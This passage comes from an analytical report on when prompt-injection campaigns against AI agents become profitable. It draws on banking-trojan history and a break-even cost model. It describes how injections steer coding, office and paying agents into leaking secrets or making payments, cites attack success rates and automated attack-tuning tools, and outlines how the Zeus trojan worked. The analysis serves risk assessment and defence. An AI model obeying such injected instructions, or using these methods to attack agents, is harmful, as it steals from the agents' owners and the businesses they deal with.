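For this kind of attack, the platform is the skill format and the products that support it. The criminal still has to get people to install the malicious skill. Whoever runs a popular collection of skills could screen them, as Apple screens apps.

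A shared platform can also help defenders, because its operator can repair a flaw for every customer, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. But when Apple finally repaired the flaw that Flashback used, about 17% of Mac users, roughly 10 million people, had versions of the system too old to receive the fix. Agents that people run on their own computers with downloaded models are more like those old Macs, because some owners will never update them.

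## How banking trojans followed online and mobile banking

Online banking is a closer precedent for agents than the Mac is, because it gave software on ordinary people's computers the power to move money. Criminals responded with banking trojans, programs that hide on a victim's computer or phone and steal from the accounts the victim uses there. British banks have published user numbers and fraud losses for much of this history, so we can check how closely the crime followed adoption.

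### What a banking trojan does

The best-known banking trojan is Zeus, which ran on Windows computers. Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues (2014), in *Why Them?*, explain how it worked. A typical theft went like this:

1. The victim unknowingly installs the trojan, for example by opening an email attachment.
2. The trojan attaches itself to the web browser and downloads a list of bank websites to watch for.
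3. It waits until the victim visits one of them, then records the username and password as the victim types.
4. It may also add a field to the bank's genuine page, such as one asking for a PIN that the bank does not normally require there.
5. The criminal logs in with the stolen details and sends money to an account he can use, or has the trojan slip a payment into the victim's own session.
6. The trojan shows the victim a false balance, which hides the loss for a while.

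A banking trojan and a hijacked agent both use the owner's authority. With a trojan, the bank receives the right password, often from the customer's usual computer, so it can't easily tell that the customer did not send the payment. A shop has the same difficulty when an approved agent follows a hidden instruction.

Trojans and prompt injections differ mainly in how the criminal gets in. A trojan needs its own code on the device, so the criminal has to get past antivirus software and persuade someone to install it, whereas an injection only needs text that an agent reads. But the agent may ignore that text, and in most cases the attacker's influence ends with the task, while a trojan follows its author's instructions every time and can wait weeks for the victim to log in.

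### Fraud and adoption in the UK

Online banking reached the UK in May 1997, according to Apacs (2007), then the country's payments association. In 2000 fewer than 3.5 million people used it, or about 7% of adults. Thieves stole passwords with phishing emails and with keyloggers, which record what someone types. Apacs said thieves had turned to customers because the banks' own systems were difficult to attack.

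The table shows four years with figures for both users and losses. The user numbers come from Apacs, Finextra's *Apacs reports surge in phishing scams* (2008), Finextra's *Half of UK net users bank online* and The Global Treasurer's *UK Online Banking Fraud Losses Increase* (2015). The losses come from Apacs, MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*, Martin's *Overall fall in fraud, but online banking losses rise* (2010) and lovemoney's *Online banking fraud rises by 48% in 2014* (2015). The 2007 loss is calculated from MPA's figures for 2008.

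| Year | People banking online | Online-banking fraud | Loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 18.1 million | £33.5 million | £1.85 |
| 2007 | 21 million | £22.6 million | £1.08 |
| 2009 | 22 million | £59.7 million | £2.71 |
| 2014 | 26.9 million | £60.4 million | £2.25 |

Losses grew with the number of users over the whole period, but often not from one year to the next. In 2007 the number of users rose by 16% while losses fell by a third. Between 2007 and 2009 the number of users hardly changed, but losses more than doubled. MPA's report on 2008 says malware was increasingly targeting customers, and New Business (2009) mentions keylogging as one of the methods.

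Losses could also change within months. According to Out-Law News (2009), thieves took £39 million in the first half of 2009, 55% more than a year earlier. The total for the year was £59.7 million, so they must have taken about £21 million in the second half.

Losses fell again in 2010, to £46.7 million, even though phishing attacks rose by 21%. East & Partners' *UK banking fraud losses at their lowest for a decade* attributes the fall to better fraud detection by banks and more up-to-date antivirus software on customers' computers.

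Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* points out that these figures cover only what banks and merchants lost, so they leave out thefts that a bank blamed on the customer and refused to refund. The number of users is also uncertain. Finextra notes that the research firm Gartner put it at about 14 million when Apacs counted 21 million.

Only a small share of customers lost money. The Global Treasurer reports 53,192 cases in 2014, or about one for every 500 users. Criminals could evidently make a living from online banking fraud even though nearly all customers avoided it each year.

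Americans also adopted online banking before the best-known malware appeared. Pew Research Center found in 2006 that the share of American internet users who banked online was holding steady. ING Direct, an internet-only bank founded in 2000, already had four million customers.

### How Zeus became a product

According to *Configuring Zeus* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2017), development of the Zeus trojan began in 2005, and it was widely used from 2007 to about 2012. Its developers sold it as a kit that let buyers without much technical knowledge build their own versions of the trojan and control the computers they infected.

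A criminal could use the same trojan to attack different banks. A separate configuration file specified which web addresses to watch, what to record and which pages to change. The instructions for changing a page are called web injects. Each inject gave an address, marked a place on the page and supplied the code to insert there. *Why Them?* reports an average of 36 lines per inject and 113 injects per configuration file.

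Separating the trojan from the injects allowed criminals to specialize. One person could maintain Zeus, another could write injects for Spanish banks, and a third could spread the trojan. Hutchings and Clayton studied four years of posts on underground forums and found criminals sharing, selling, stealing and trading configuration files. Some offered Zeus as a subscription. Criminals would need a similar business to turn prompt injection into an industrialized campaign.

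SpyEye, a rival kit to Zeus, stored its list of targets inside the program, so criminals had to release a new version to change the list. The source code of Zeus leaked in 2011, and other criminals used it to build variants such as Citadel. By 2013, according to the security company Dell SecureWorks, banking trojans were targeting more than 900 financial institutions in over 65 countries.

The group behind Gameover Zeus started as users of the ordinary kit. *GameOver Zeus* describes how its members first dealt with each other as suppliers and customers, then formed an organized fraud ring that mostly took over companies' bank accounts. It estimates the losses at $100 million, and probably more, because the group had worked in many countries since at least 2009. For comparison, all online-banking fraud in the UK came to £59.7 million in 2009. A few well-organized criminals who targeted large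 accounts could therefore cause losses on the scale of a whole country's online-banking fraud.

### Which banks Zeus attacked

Every Zeus configuration file listed the banks its operator was targeting. Tajalizadehkhoob and her colleagues used these lists to study how criminals chose their targets, and in particular whether they preferred large banks.

The Dutch security company Fox-IT had collected the files between 2009 and early 2013. It ran live copies of Zeus on decoy computers, or imitated an infected computer, and saved the instructions it received. Of about 145,000 captured files, 10,673 could be decrypted and listed at least one target. These files listed 2,412 websites in 92 countries, mostly those of financial companies.

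The researchers counted how many separate botnets targeted each bank in a given week and averaged the counts over time. They did not just count how often each bank appeared in the files, because one gang might send out a new file every day and another only once a month. They told botnets apart by the encryption keys in the files and found 2,131 keys, though one criminal could have used several.

About 15% of the websites received 90% of the attacks. Criminals targeted 88 websites in all 216 weeks, and 1,108 for four weeks or less. The researchers interpret the brief attacks as trial and error, in which a gang would write injects for a new bank, wait a few weeks for victims and give up if the results were poor.

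#### Size as an entry threshold

The United States had about 6,500 banks and similar institutions, and only 175 of them appeared in the files. Those 175 included 48 of the 50 largest, and the other two used outside companies for online banking that Zeus also targeted. About 2% of the smaller institutions appeared. The researchers conclude that criminals rarely attack a bank until it reaches a certain size.

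Suppose a gang controls 10,000 infected computers and pays $500 for injects that work on one bank. If 10% of the victims are customers of that bank, the gang has 1,000 accounts to try, at 50 cents each. If only 0.1% are, it has ten accounts, at $50 each. The share of infected computers that belong to a bank's customers is a kind of target density.

Above the threshold, size explained much less. The average number of botnets attacking each of the 50 largest US banks per week ranged from fewer than one to 20, and deposits accounted for about a quarter of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.25). Worldwide, financial websites with more visitors tended to stay under attack longer, but the correlation was weak (0.19).

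The size threshold is uncertain. Many small American banks did not offer online banking or had another company run it, so their absence from the files does not prove that criminals considered them too small. The comparison of deposits also covers only the top 50, which makes the effect of size harder to detect. The study includes no figure for how many customers a bank needed before criminals took an interest.

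#### The ceiling on attacks

The number of websites under attack stayed at around 600 a month, although criminals tried about 119 new ones each month. The number of new botnets fell from 48 a month to 33 after the 2011 leak. Security companies had predicted that the leak would lead to many more attacks, because anyone could now use Zeus for free.

Injects were cheap as well. On average, the same piece of code appeared 27 times in different files, and successive injects for the same web address were usually more than 90% alike. The researchers therefore doubt that the cost of malware was holding criminals back, and suggest looking for other bottlenecks, such as recruiting money mules.

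The way Fox-IT collected the files may partly explain the ceiling. Few of the files belonged to the newer variants, many of which became active in 2012. If gangs were moving from Zeus to Citadel, the number of Zeus botnets could have fallen while the total number of attacks rose. But this would not explain why the number of targets was already flat before the leak.

The study still gives reason to doubt that crime against agents will surge as soon as somebody publishes a good injection kit. Mirai spread widely after its creator released the code, as an earlier section described, but Zeus apparently did not. Mirai's users only had to overload websites, while Zeus's users had to get money out of banks.

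### Why mules were scarcer than passwords

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explain why getting the money out was so hard. They start from Regulation E, which limits an American consumer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50. Most banks promise to refund the full loss.

Florêncio and Herley infer that any transfer requiring only a password must be reversible, which makes it of little use to a thief. If a bank let customers use only a password to send money in a way that nobody could trace or reverse, it would soon face false claims. Customers could send the money to themselves, blame a thief and demand a refund, and the bank would have to pay.

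A thief can use a money mule to turn a reversible bank transfer into a payment that can't be reversed. In one example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who believes he has a job handling payments for a foreign company. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, which can't be reversed. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her and takes back the $9,000 from the mule, who loses $8,100 overall while the thief keeps the money he received. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

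Each theft therefore uses up a mule. The journalist Brian Krebs, who told Florêncio and Herley's readers much of what they know about the trade, found that most mules handle only one transfer. The number of successful thefts in a month is then roughly

N = min(A, M × t)

where A is the number of accounts the thieves can get into, M is the number of mules and t is the number of transfers each mule completes.

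Criminals had more stolen passwords than they could use, because they had too few mules to move the money. Researchers who examined a botnet called Torpig found 8,310 bank logins in ten days, or about 25,000 a month. If its owners had 100 mules who each made one transfer a month, they could rob only 100 accounts in that time. They could have doubled their income by recruiting twice as many mules, but not by stealing more passwords. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that stolen logins could outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to one.

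Banks also reversed many transfers that had already gone through. Florêncio and Herley list five of Krebs's cases in which thieves took a total of $5 million from businesses and other organizations, and the banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of it. According to *Why Them?*, one multinational bank let payments it had identified as fraudulent continue until it could identify the mule. The gang lost a mule each time and could not tell in advance which payments would fail.

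Taking small amounts is not an easy way around the problem. To take $10,000 from one account in payments of $10, a thief needs 1,000 payments to go unnoticed. For an even chance of success, the chance p of the owner noticing each one must satisfy

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ > 0.5

so p must be below 0.07%. A thief who takes $10 from each of 1,000 different people is in a better position, because one complaint does not stop the other payments. This is how a campaign against shopping agents might work, unless a bank or card network notices that all the money is going to the same seller.

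#### Objections to the mule argument

Low prices for stolen bank logins are part of the evidence that money mules were scarce, but they don't prove it. Sellers on underground forums asked $500 for logins to accounts holding $10 million, which suggests that emptying the accounts was the hard part. But Florêncio and Herley themselves warn that nobody had seen such a sale completed and that many offers were probably fraudulent. Fake logins would be cheap even if mules were plentiful.

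Krebs objected that the argument overlooks the main victims, small and medium-sized businesses, which have to bear such losses themselves (jabenninghoff, 2012, *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*). Florêncio and Herley had limited their argument to American consumers and acknowledged that small businesses were better targets. They calculated that thieves who robbed 1% of 1.25 million businesses each year and took $10,000 from each would make $125 million a year. The losses attributed to Gameover Zeus show that this order of magnitude was realistic.

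Criminals could also find more mules. SecurityWeek describes accomplices who flew to the United States on temporary visas, opened accounts with fake passports and collected stolen transfers. Cheap flights made the same method profitable within Europe. A bottleneck like the supply of mules makes theft more expensive but does not limit it permanently.

### From text-message codes to phone trojans

Banks responded to stolen passwords by asking for a second proof of identity. Many sent the customer a code by text message and would not make a payment without it. A criminal who had infected only the customer's computer could no longer finish the theft.

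So criminals began infecting phones as well. A trojan on the computer could add a box to the bank's page asking for the customer's phone number, then send that number a link to a supposed security app. The app forwarded the bank's messages to the criminal, who then had both the password and the code. *Why Them?* notes that Zeus had versions for BlackBerry and Android phones from 2012.

Once people did their banking in apps, a criminal needed access only to the phone. Android trojans commonly use overlays, false screens that appear on top of a real app. When the trojan detects that the victim has opened a banking app, it covers the app with a copy of the login screen. The victim types the password into the copy, and the trojan sends it to the criminal.

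More advanced trojans can make the payment themselves. They usually request access to Android's accessibility features, which help people with disabilities by letting one app read the screen and press buttons in another. With this permission, a trojan can open the banking app, enter a payee and an amount, copy the code from an incoming message and confirm the payment. No criminal has to be watching, so a gang can steal from many victims at once.

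This kind of automated transfer is the closest precedent in malware for a hijacked browser agent, since both operate another program's screens in the owner's name. But the trojan's author has to write instructions for each bank's app and update them when the bank moves a button, whereas an agent finds the button by itself.

#### Pix and faster payments

Instant payments help such thieves by leaving banks less time to react. In November 2020 Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant-payment system that moves money between accounts within seconds, at any time of day. By September 2021 researchers had found an Android trojan designed to empty victims' accounts through Pix, and others followed. Mules were still useful, because each Pix transfer goes to an account with a registered owner. But the money could now pass through several accounts before the victim noticed.

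Brazilian gangs had been writing banking trojans for years and only had to adapt them to Pix, so the short delay in Brazil does not mean that Pix created this kind of crime. The discovery of a trojan also does not show how much it stole.

The UK introduced its own system, Faster Payments, at the end of May 2008. According to MPA, the industry did not think the new system had increased losses, because losses in the second half of that year were about the same as in the first. Losses did rise in the first half of 2009, but the industry attributed this mainly to more sophisticated methods. Tajalizadehkhoob and her colleagues nevertheless suspect that near-instant transfers were one reason Zeus attacked European banks so often. In the United States, some banks did not let customers send money to other banks online.

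#### Phone banking fraud today

Recent British figures count fraud through websites, apps and telephone calls together as remote banking fraud. Which?'s *Fraud losses continue to climb with over £1.3bn stolen in 2021* puts the 2021 loss at £199.5 million. By 2025 it had fallen to £104.4 million, according to the banking trade body UK Finance (2026).

In 2025, losses fell by 27%, but the number of cases rose by 11%, mainly because mobile banking cases increased by 21%. The average loss per case therefore fell by about a third.

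It is not clear how many of these cases involved a trojan. Which? mentions fraudsters who pose as trusted organizations, and UK Finance describes criminals who talk people into revealing their one-time codes. A criminal does not need malware to intercept a code that the victim will read out over the phone.

### Persuading the owner instead

The largest change in British bank fraud was the move to *authorized push payment* fraud, which relies on persuading the account holder to send the money rather than on better trojans. UK Finance's *Fraud the Facts 2021* (2021) explains that criminals turned to such scams to get around banks' security systems. Losses were £576.4 million in 2025, up 19%, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). That is more than five times the loss from remote banking fraud.

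Prompt injection resembles these scams in some ways more than it resembles a trojan. In both, the criminal writes a message to persuade whoever has the authority to act, which in an injection is the owner's agent. Gangs that run payment scams already know how to write lures, send them in bulk and move the proceeds through mules, so they may be better prepared to try injection than malware writers are.

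The consumers Florêncio and Herley describe got their money back because they had not approved the transfers, but a person deceived into approving one has a weaker claim. Under the voluntary code that British banks adopted in 2019, victims of this kind of deception recovered £147 million in 2020, or 47% of the losses in the cases it covered. An agent's owner who has approved spending in advance could also have a weaker claim.

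### Which lessons apply to agents

The shortage of money mules also limits theft using agents that pay through banks. A gang that already has more stolen passwords than mules gains little from a prompt injection that gives it access to more accounts. The shortage matters much less for stealing cryptocurrency, which few agents hold, or software secrets, which many coding agents can reach. The history of bank fraud is therefore a reason to expect criminals to exploit coding agents before agents that pay invoices.

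Criminals probably also need a minimum number of potential victims before attacking agents is worthwhile, though that number may be lower than it was for banks. A gang had to write web injects for each bank, which was profitable only if enough of its victims were customers there. The same prompt injection may work on many agents. But a change to the model can break it, whereas criminals could use the same web inject for months because banks seldom changed their pages.

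Every payment stolen by a banking trojan had to pass through a bank, which could compare it with the customer's usual behaviour regardless of which trojan had sent it. Card issuers can do the same for purchases by agents. But nobody is in that position when an agent forwards a password-reset email or publishes a malicious package, because no single company sees all such actions or has to refund the victims.

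### How long crime took to catch up

The delay between adoption and mass crime depends on where one starts and stops counting:

| Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| UK online banking begins, 1997 | Wide use of Zeus, 2007 | About 10 years |
| About 7% of UK adults bank online, 2000 | Wide use of Zeus, 2007 | About 7 years |
| About 7% of UK adults bank online, 2000 | £23.2 million of fraud, 2005 | At most 5 years |
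| Pix begins, November 2020 | First trojan for Pix known, September 2021 | Under 1 year |

These delays range from less than a year to a decade, and they do not all measure the same thing. British banks were already losing millions to fraud before Zeus, while the first trojan for Pix was at most the start of a crime wave.

One precedent isn't enough to narrow the range. Early online banking grew at the same time as fast home internet connections, the market for malware and the banks' own defences, and any of these could have determined how quickly trojans followed. Brazil already had mobile banking and experienced gangs when Pix launched.

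Criminals already have forums, mules and buyers for stolen data, as they did when Pix launched, which suggests a short delay before they attack agents. But few people use agents to move money, and those who do move little, as with online banking in 2000. An estimate of when crime against agents will become profitable therefore has to be based mainly on what a campaign would cost and earn, and only secondarily on how many years have passed.

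## Adoption thresholds for profitable injection campaigns

A criminal who sends one injection to a million people pays to prepare and send it, but earns only where a suitable agent reads the text, obeys it and gives him something he can keep. The break-even density is the target density at which a campaign earns as much as it costs.

### The break-even formula

The result depends on seven quantities:

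- N is the number of messages. A message can be an email, a GitHub issue or one visit to a planted web page.
- k is the cost of each message.
- F is the fixed cost of finding wording that works and building the tools to collect the loot.
- q is the target density, the share of messages that a suitable agent with the right authority reads.
- s is the share of those agents that obey.
- v is the value of one success.
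- c is the share of that value the thief keeps after fraud checks, refunds and payments to accomplices.

On average each message brings in q × s × v × c, so the profit is

N(qsvc − k) − F

The profit is zero when

q* = (k + F/N)/(svc)

The fraction is the full cost of one message, including its share of the preparation cost, divided by the amount the thief can expect to keep each time a suitable agent reads the message.

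A criminal who only breaks even would do better to stay with ordinary phishing if that pays. Suppose the same effort would earn him a net amount r per message in another crime. Injection then has to earn r as well, so

q* = (k + F/N + r)/(svc)

O'Donnell's model of Mac malware left out the cost of learning to attack a new platform, which is part of F here.

### An illustrative campaign

Suppose a thief sends 1,000,000 messages at $0.001 each after spending $20,000 on preparation. One agent in 100 obeys, and each success yields $200, of which he keeps 20%. These numbers are all assumptions chosen to show how the formula works.

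Each message costs 2.1 cents in full, and the thief can expect to keep 40 cents per suitable agent, so

q* = 0.021/0.40 = 5.25%

At that density, 52,500 suitable agents read the text and 525 follow its instructions. Those 525 yield $105,000, of which the thief keeps $21,000, the same amount he spent.

| Change to the example | Break-even density |
|---|---|
| None | 5.25% |
| One agent in 1,000 obeys | 52.5% |
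| Each success is worth $5,000 | 0.21% |
| The thief keeps 80% | 1.31% |
| Another crime would earn 2 cents per message | 10.25% |

Doubling the density brings the thief as close to a profit as doubling s, v or c would. Adoption can double quickly, as paid seats for Microsoft's Copilot did in the first half of 2026, but the other quantities can vary much more. A publishing token may be worth hundreds of times as much as a few lines of meeting notes, and a new model may follow injected instructions a tenth as often as the old one. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to when attacks will be profitable unless one also knows what the agents hold and how often they follow such instructions.

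In the example, if fewer than about one agent in 1,900 obeys the injected instructions, the break-even density is above 100%, so the campaign would lose money even if everyone had a suitable agent.

Sending more messages lowers the break-even density because it spreads the cost of preparation over more of them. With ten million messages, the break-even density falls to 0.75%. It can never fall below k/(svc), which is 0.25% here, because below that density a message earns less on average than it costs to send.

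### How often agents obey

AI developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several developers. The benchmark follows the public competition described earlier but has 28 new scenarios, in which a successful injection causes irreversible harm such as data theft or an unintended payment. Anthropic tested the models with 1,130 attacks, selected because they tended to work on several models.

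Gray Swan has since released a public tracker that covers newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of its results. The tracker may not use the same scenarios, so small differences in the table mean little.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Source |
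|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not given | 43.9% | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not given | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Not given | 94.3% | iAfrica |

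A mass mailing usually gets one attempt at each agent, so the single-attempt rates matter most. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the break-even density would be 1.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 26% against Claude Opus 5.

The success rate over 15 attempts is a better guide to an attack on one public inbox. With a 3.1% success rate per attempt on Sol, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured figure is only 20%, so in some scenarios nearly every wording probably fails.

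Anthropic has an interest in these results, since its model came out best. But it tested Claude without the extra safeguards its products use, while the rival models may have had theirs, so the comparison did not favour Claude in that respect. Anthropic's models also rank near the top of the tracker, which Gray Swan says it funds independently.

Models' safety rankings can change with the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna. Luna therefore looks slightly safer than Sol in those tests but much less safe in Gray Swan's. Few developers publish enough to settle such conflicts. A June 2026 VentureBeat comparison of four companies found that only Anthropic showed how success rises with repeated attempts, and that Google published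 no injection results.

The success rate of injection attacks also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports success rates of 4.8% against agents that call tools and 2.5% against coding agents.

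Other benchmarks give higher averages. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a wide range of models without defences. The attack success rate was 19.6% according to a language-model judge and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. That difference of 4.2 percentage points is larger than the single-attempt rate for any model in the table.

### Copied attacks and tuned attacks

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how much more often injections succeed when an attacker adapts them to the target. The researchers started with 1,024 browser-agent tasks, each with a prewritten injection, and these injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. They then allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised the injection after each failure. The success rate rose from 2.05% to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49% to 65.23% against GPT-5.5. Against the other five models, it rose to between 78.81%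 and 95.41%.

A criminal who sends text to strangers seldom sees how their agents respond, so he can't tailor the text to each agent, and his results should be closer to the lower figures. If an agent answers his emails, he can learn from the replies and may get closer to the higher figures.

It was also harder to make agents change something in an application than to make them give a false or manipulated answer. After tuning, 40.57% of the attacks on Sonnet 5 that aimed only at its answer succeeded, compared with 7.90% of those that required a change in the application. Orders and payments are such changes, so an average over all attacks may overstate how often a thief could make an agent pay.

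### Why laboratory rates differ from field rates

Tests give attackers advantages they usually lack in real campaigns. The organizers of Gray Swan's competition call their success rates an upper bound for a single exchange, because competitors knew a lot about each agent's task. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts increase the chance that someone notices. Its browser test uses only cases in which the agent is certain to see the attack. In a real campaign, many agents never open the message, which lowers q.

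Tests of the model alone also leave out the defences around it. In Anthropic's browser test, 3.70% of injection attempts succeeded against Opus 5 when it used extended thinking. None succeeded with *auto mode*, which checks incoming text for injections and has a separate classifier that can block dangerous actions.

A new attack can succeed much more often than earlier tests suggest. A test that Anthropic commissioned found no successes in 72 scenarios, each run ten times, but *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) later reported a success rate of 60% to 80% in a small sample.

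The competition's averages include every failed draft, so they may understate the success rate of a careful criminal, who would test many wordings on his own copy of the product and send only the best. When the organizers reran successful attacks against the same models, at least half worked again on Claude and GPT models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

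If half of all suitable agents obeyed the injected instructions, the break-even density in the example would be only 0.1%. But the organizers reran each attack in the scenario it was written for, whereas a criminal's text has to work in mailboxes he has never seen.

Willison (2026) describes a public challenge that comes a little closer to field conditions. An email agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had a secret to protect and explicit rules against obeying instructions in email. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts to extract the secret failed. The attempts were not independent or of equal quality, but if they had been, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, too low for the example campaign to be profitable at any level of adoption. Willison warns that the result does not guarantee that the next attempt will fail.

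For the example campaign, s could therefore plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to a half, which puts the break-even density anywhere from 0.1% to more than 100%. This uncertainty is much larger than any disagreement about how many people use agents.

### How long an attack keeps working

A fix on the maker's own servers, like the one for EchoLeak, leaves the thief fewer messages over which to spread his preparation. If he can reach n people a day and the attack lasts T days, then N = nT and

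q* = (k + F/(nT))/(svc)

Suppose the thief in the example reaches 50,000 people a day:

| Life of the attack | Messages | Break-even density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 100,000 | 50.25% |
| 20 days | 1,000,000 | 5.25% |
| 120 days | 6,000,000 | 1.08% |

A spammer could send all his email on the first day, though a sudden flood is easier to notice. The limit matters more for text on a web page, which has no effect until agents visit, and for an attack like EchoLeak, which has no effect until a user asks a suitable question.

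After researchers reported the flaws described earlier, fixes took from under a week (ServiceNow's most serious flaw) to about four months (EchoLeak). A criminal would not report a flaw he found, so he might have longer to exploit it. But a campaign that reached a million people would give the agent's maker many copies of the injected text to examine, and the maker would treat real thefts as more urgent than a researcher's report. A mass campaign therefore seems more likely to keep working for days or weeks than for several months.

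A new model can also stop an attack that nobody has noticed. Anthropic published its card for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, according to VentureBeat. Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September. In coding tests with extended thinking, an automated attack tool developed on earlier models succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. If a thief's wording lost effectiveness in the same proportion, he would need more than 12 times the density to break even, unless he paid to develop new wording.

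Some attacks, such as the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, don't exploit a flaw that a maker could fix. Makers could still train models to distrust suspicious instructions, and npm could remove the malicious package. But a thief could write another file and publish another package, so he would lose only part of F each time.

### Four kinds of agent compared

The next table applies the formula to the four kinds of agent. It assumes a cost of 2.1 cents per message and a success rate of 1% in every row. Other entries not based on published figures are marked as assumed.

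| Kind of agent | Present density | Value of a success | Share the thief keeps | Break-even density | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office copilot | At most 1.3% to 2% of Microsoft 365 business users | $50 (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | 42% | Far |
| Event-triggered agent | Unknown | $500 (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 2.1% | Unknown |
| Coding agent | Unknown | $150 (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 2.8% | Probably near for some open projects, otherwise unknown |
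| Paying agent | About 0.4% of online purchases | $218, the average agent order | 20% (assumed) | 4.8% | Far for shopping, unknown for cryptocurrency |

#### Office copilots

The density for copilots is an upper bound because it counts every weekly user. The assumed value per success is low because turning stolen text into money takes a lot of work. Even if a success were worth ten times as much, the break-even density would be 4.2%, still above the current upper bound.

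If half of the copilots followed the injected instructions, the break-even density would fall to 0.84%. A flaw like EchoLeak might make that success rate possible for a while, if the wording worked reliably and most copilots retrieved the email.

#### Event-triggered agents

For these agents, reach means the number of public addresses contacted, such as customer-service inboxes, rather than the number of employees. In the example, a thief who writes to a million addresses needs about 21,000 suitable agents among them. No published count shows whether that many exist, but the thief could estimate their density from the replies to a test message.

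#### Coding agents

The $150 for coding agents is an average that assumes one obedient agent in 100 gives up a publishing token worth $10,000, as in the earlier supply-chain example, and each of the others gives up secrets worth $50. If one in ten gave up such a token, the average would be about $1,045 and the break-even density would be 0.4%.

An attacker can also choose which projects to target instead of writing to everyone, because open-source projects usually publish their build settings, which can reveal whether an agent reads issues filed by strangers. The earlier campaign against 1,000 projects would make a profit if the preparation cost less than $10,000. A gang that already steals secrets through malicious packages might spend far less, so adoption among these projects looks close to the threshold.

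Malicious skills and tools are even better targeted, since nearly everyone who installs one has an agent, but attackers have to get people to install them first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components and found prompt injection or the related method of tool poisoning in 26% of the agent skills it had flagged as suspicious. The figure indicates how people attack through skills, but not how many agents obeyed or how much the attackers earned.

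#### Paying agents

Bain's estimate of the present density is about a twelfth of the break-even density in the table. This estimate is a reasonable stand-in for target density if a thief plants his text on product pages where most visitors are people. A thief who mainly attracts agents, for instance with a page that people would never find, would do better.

A twelvefold gap may not last if spending through Stripe's Link wallet keeps growing as fast as it did in the autumn of 2026. But the success rate may be below the assumed 1%, because the injection has to make the agent buy something, not just give a bad answer.

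Cryptocurrency would change the result because a thief can keep most of what he steals. If a success were worth $5,000 and he kept 80%, one suitable agent per 1,900 messages would be enough, but few agents hold $5,000. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send crypto payments. Planting such text costs little, so even attackers who expect few victims may try it.

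### Targeted attacks need no minimum adoption

The threshold does not apply to a thief who knows that a particular company's agent pays invoices.

Suppose he spends $20,000 on this one company, has 15 attempts and expects to keep 20% of whatever he takes. If one of the attempts succeeds 20% of the time, as against GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's test, he breaks even when he can take

20,000/(0.2 × 0.2) = $500,000

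At a 2% success rate, the rate against Claude Opus 5, the thief would need an invoice of $5 million. With an attack as reliable as wunderwuzzi's, which succeeds around 70% of the time, he would need one of about $143,000. Large companies do pay invoices of that size, so low adoption does not protect them. But the thief has to research each victim, so these would be individual robberies rather than an industrialized campaign, and he could send the same false invoice to an employee instead.

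A criminal who writes only to people known to have agents still faces a threshold, because he must recover the cost of preparation. In the illustrative campaign, sending a million emails costs $1,000 and preparation costs $20,000. A perfect list would save nearly all of the $1,000, but he would still need about 50,000 suitable agents to cover the preparation. Good lists help most when messages are expensive or when unsuitable recipients would report the attack.

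### Cheaper AI lowers the cost of attacks

Criminals can now automate much of the preparation. *IterInject* (2026) describes a program that rewrites an injection after each failure. Its successful attacks on four open-weight models took about three tries on average, and it succeeded in 237 of 248 cases against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a system in which eight teams of two AI agents search for a working injection, with a limit of 320 tries.

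Human attackers are not expensive either. Gray Swan's competition had a prize pool of $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 in prize money per attack. However, many of the attacks were similar, and some participants presumably competed for fun or reputation.

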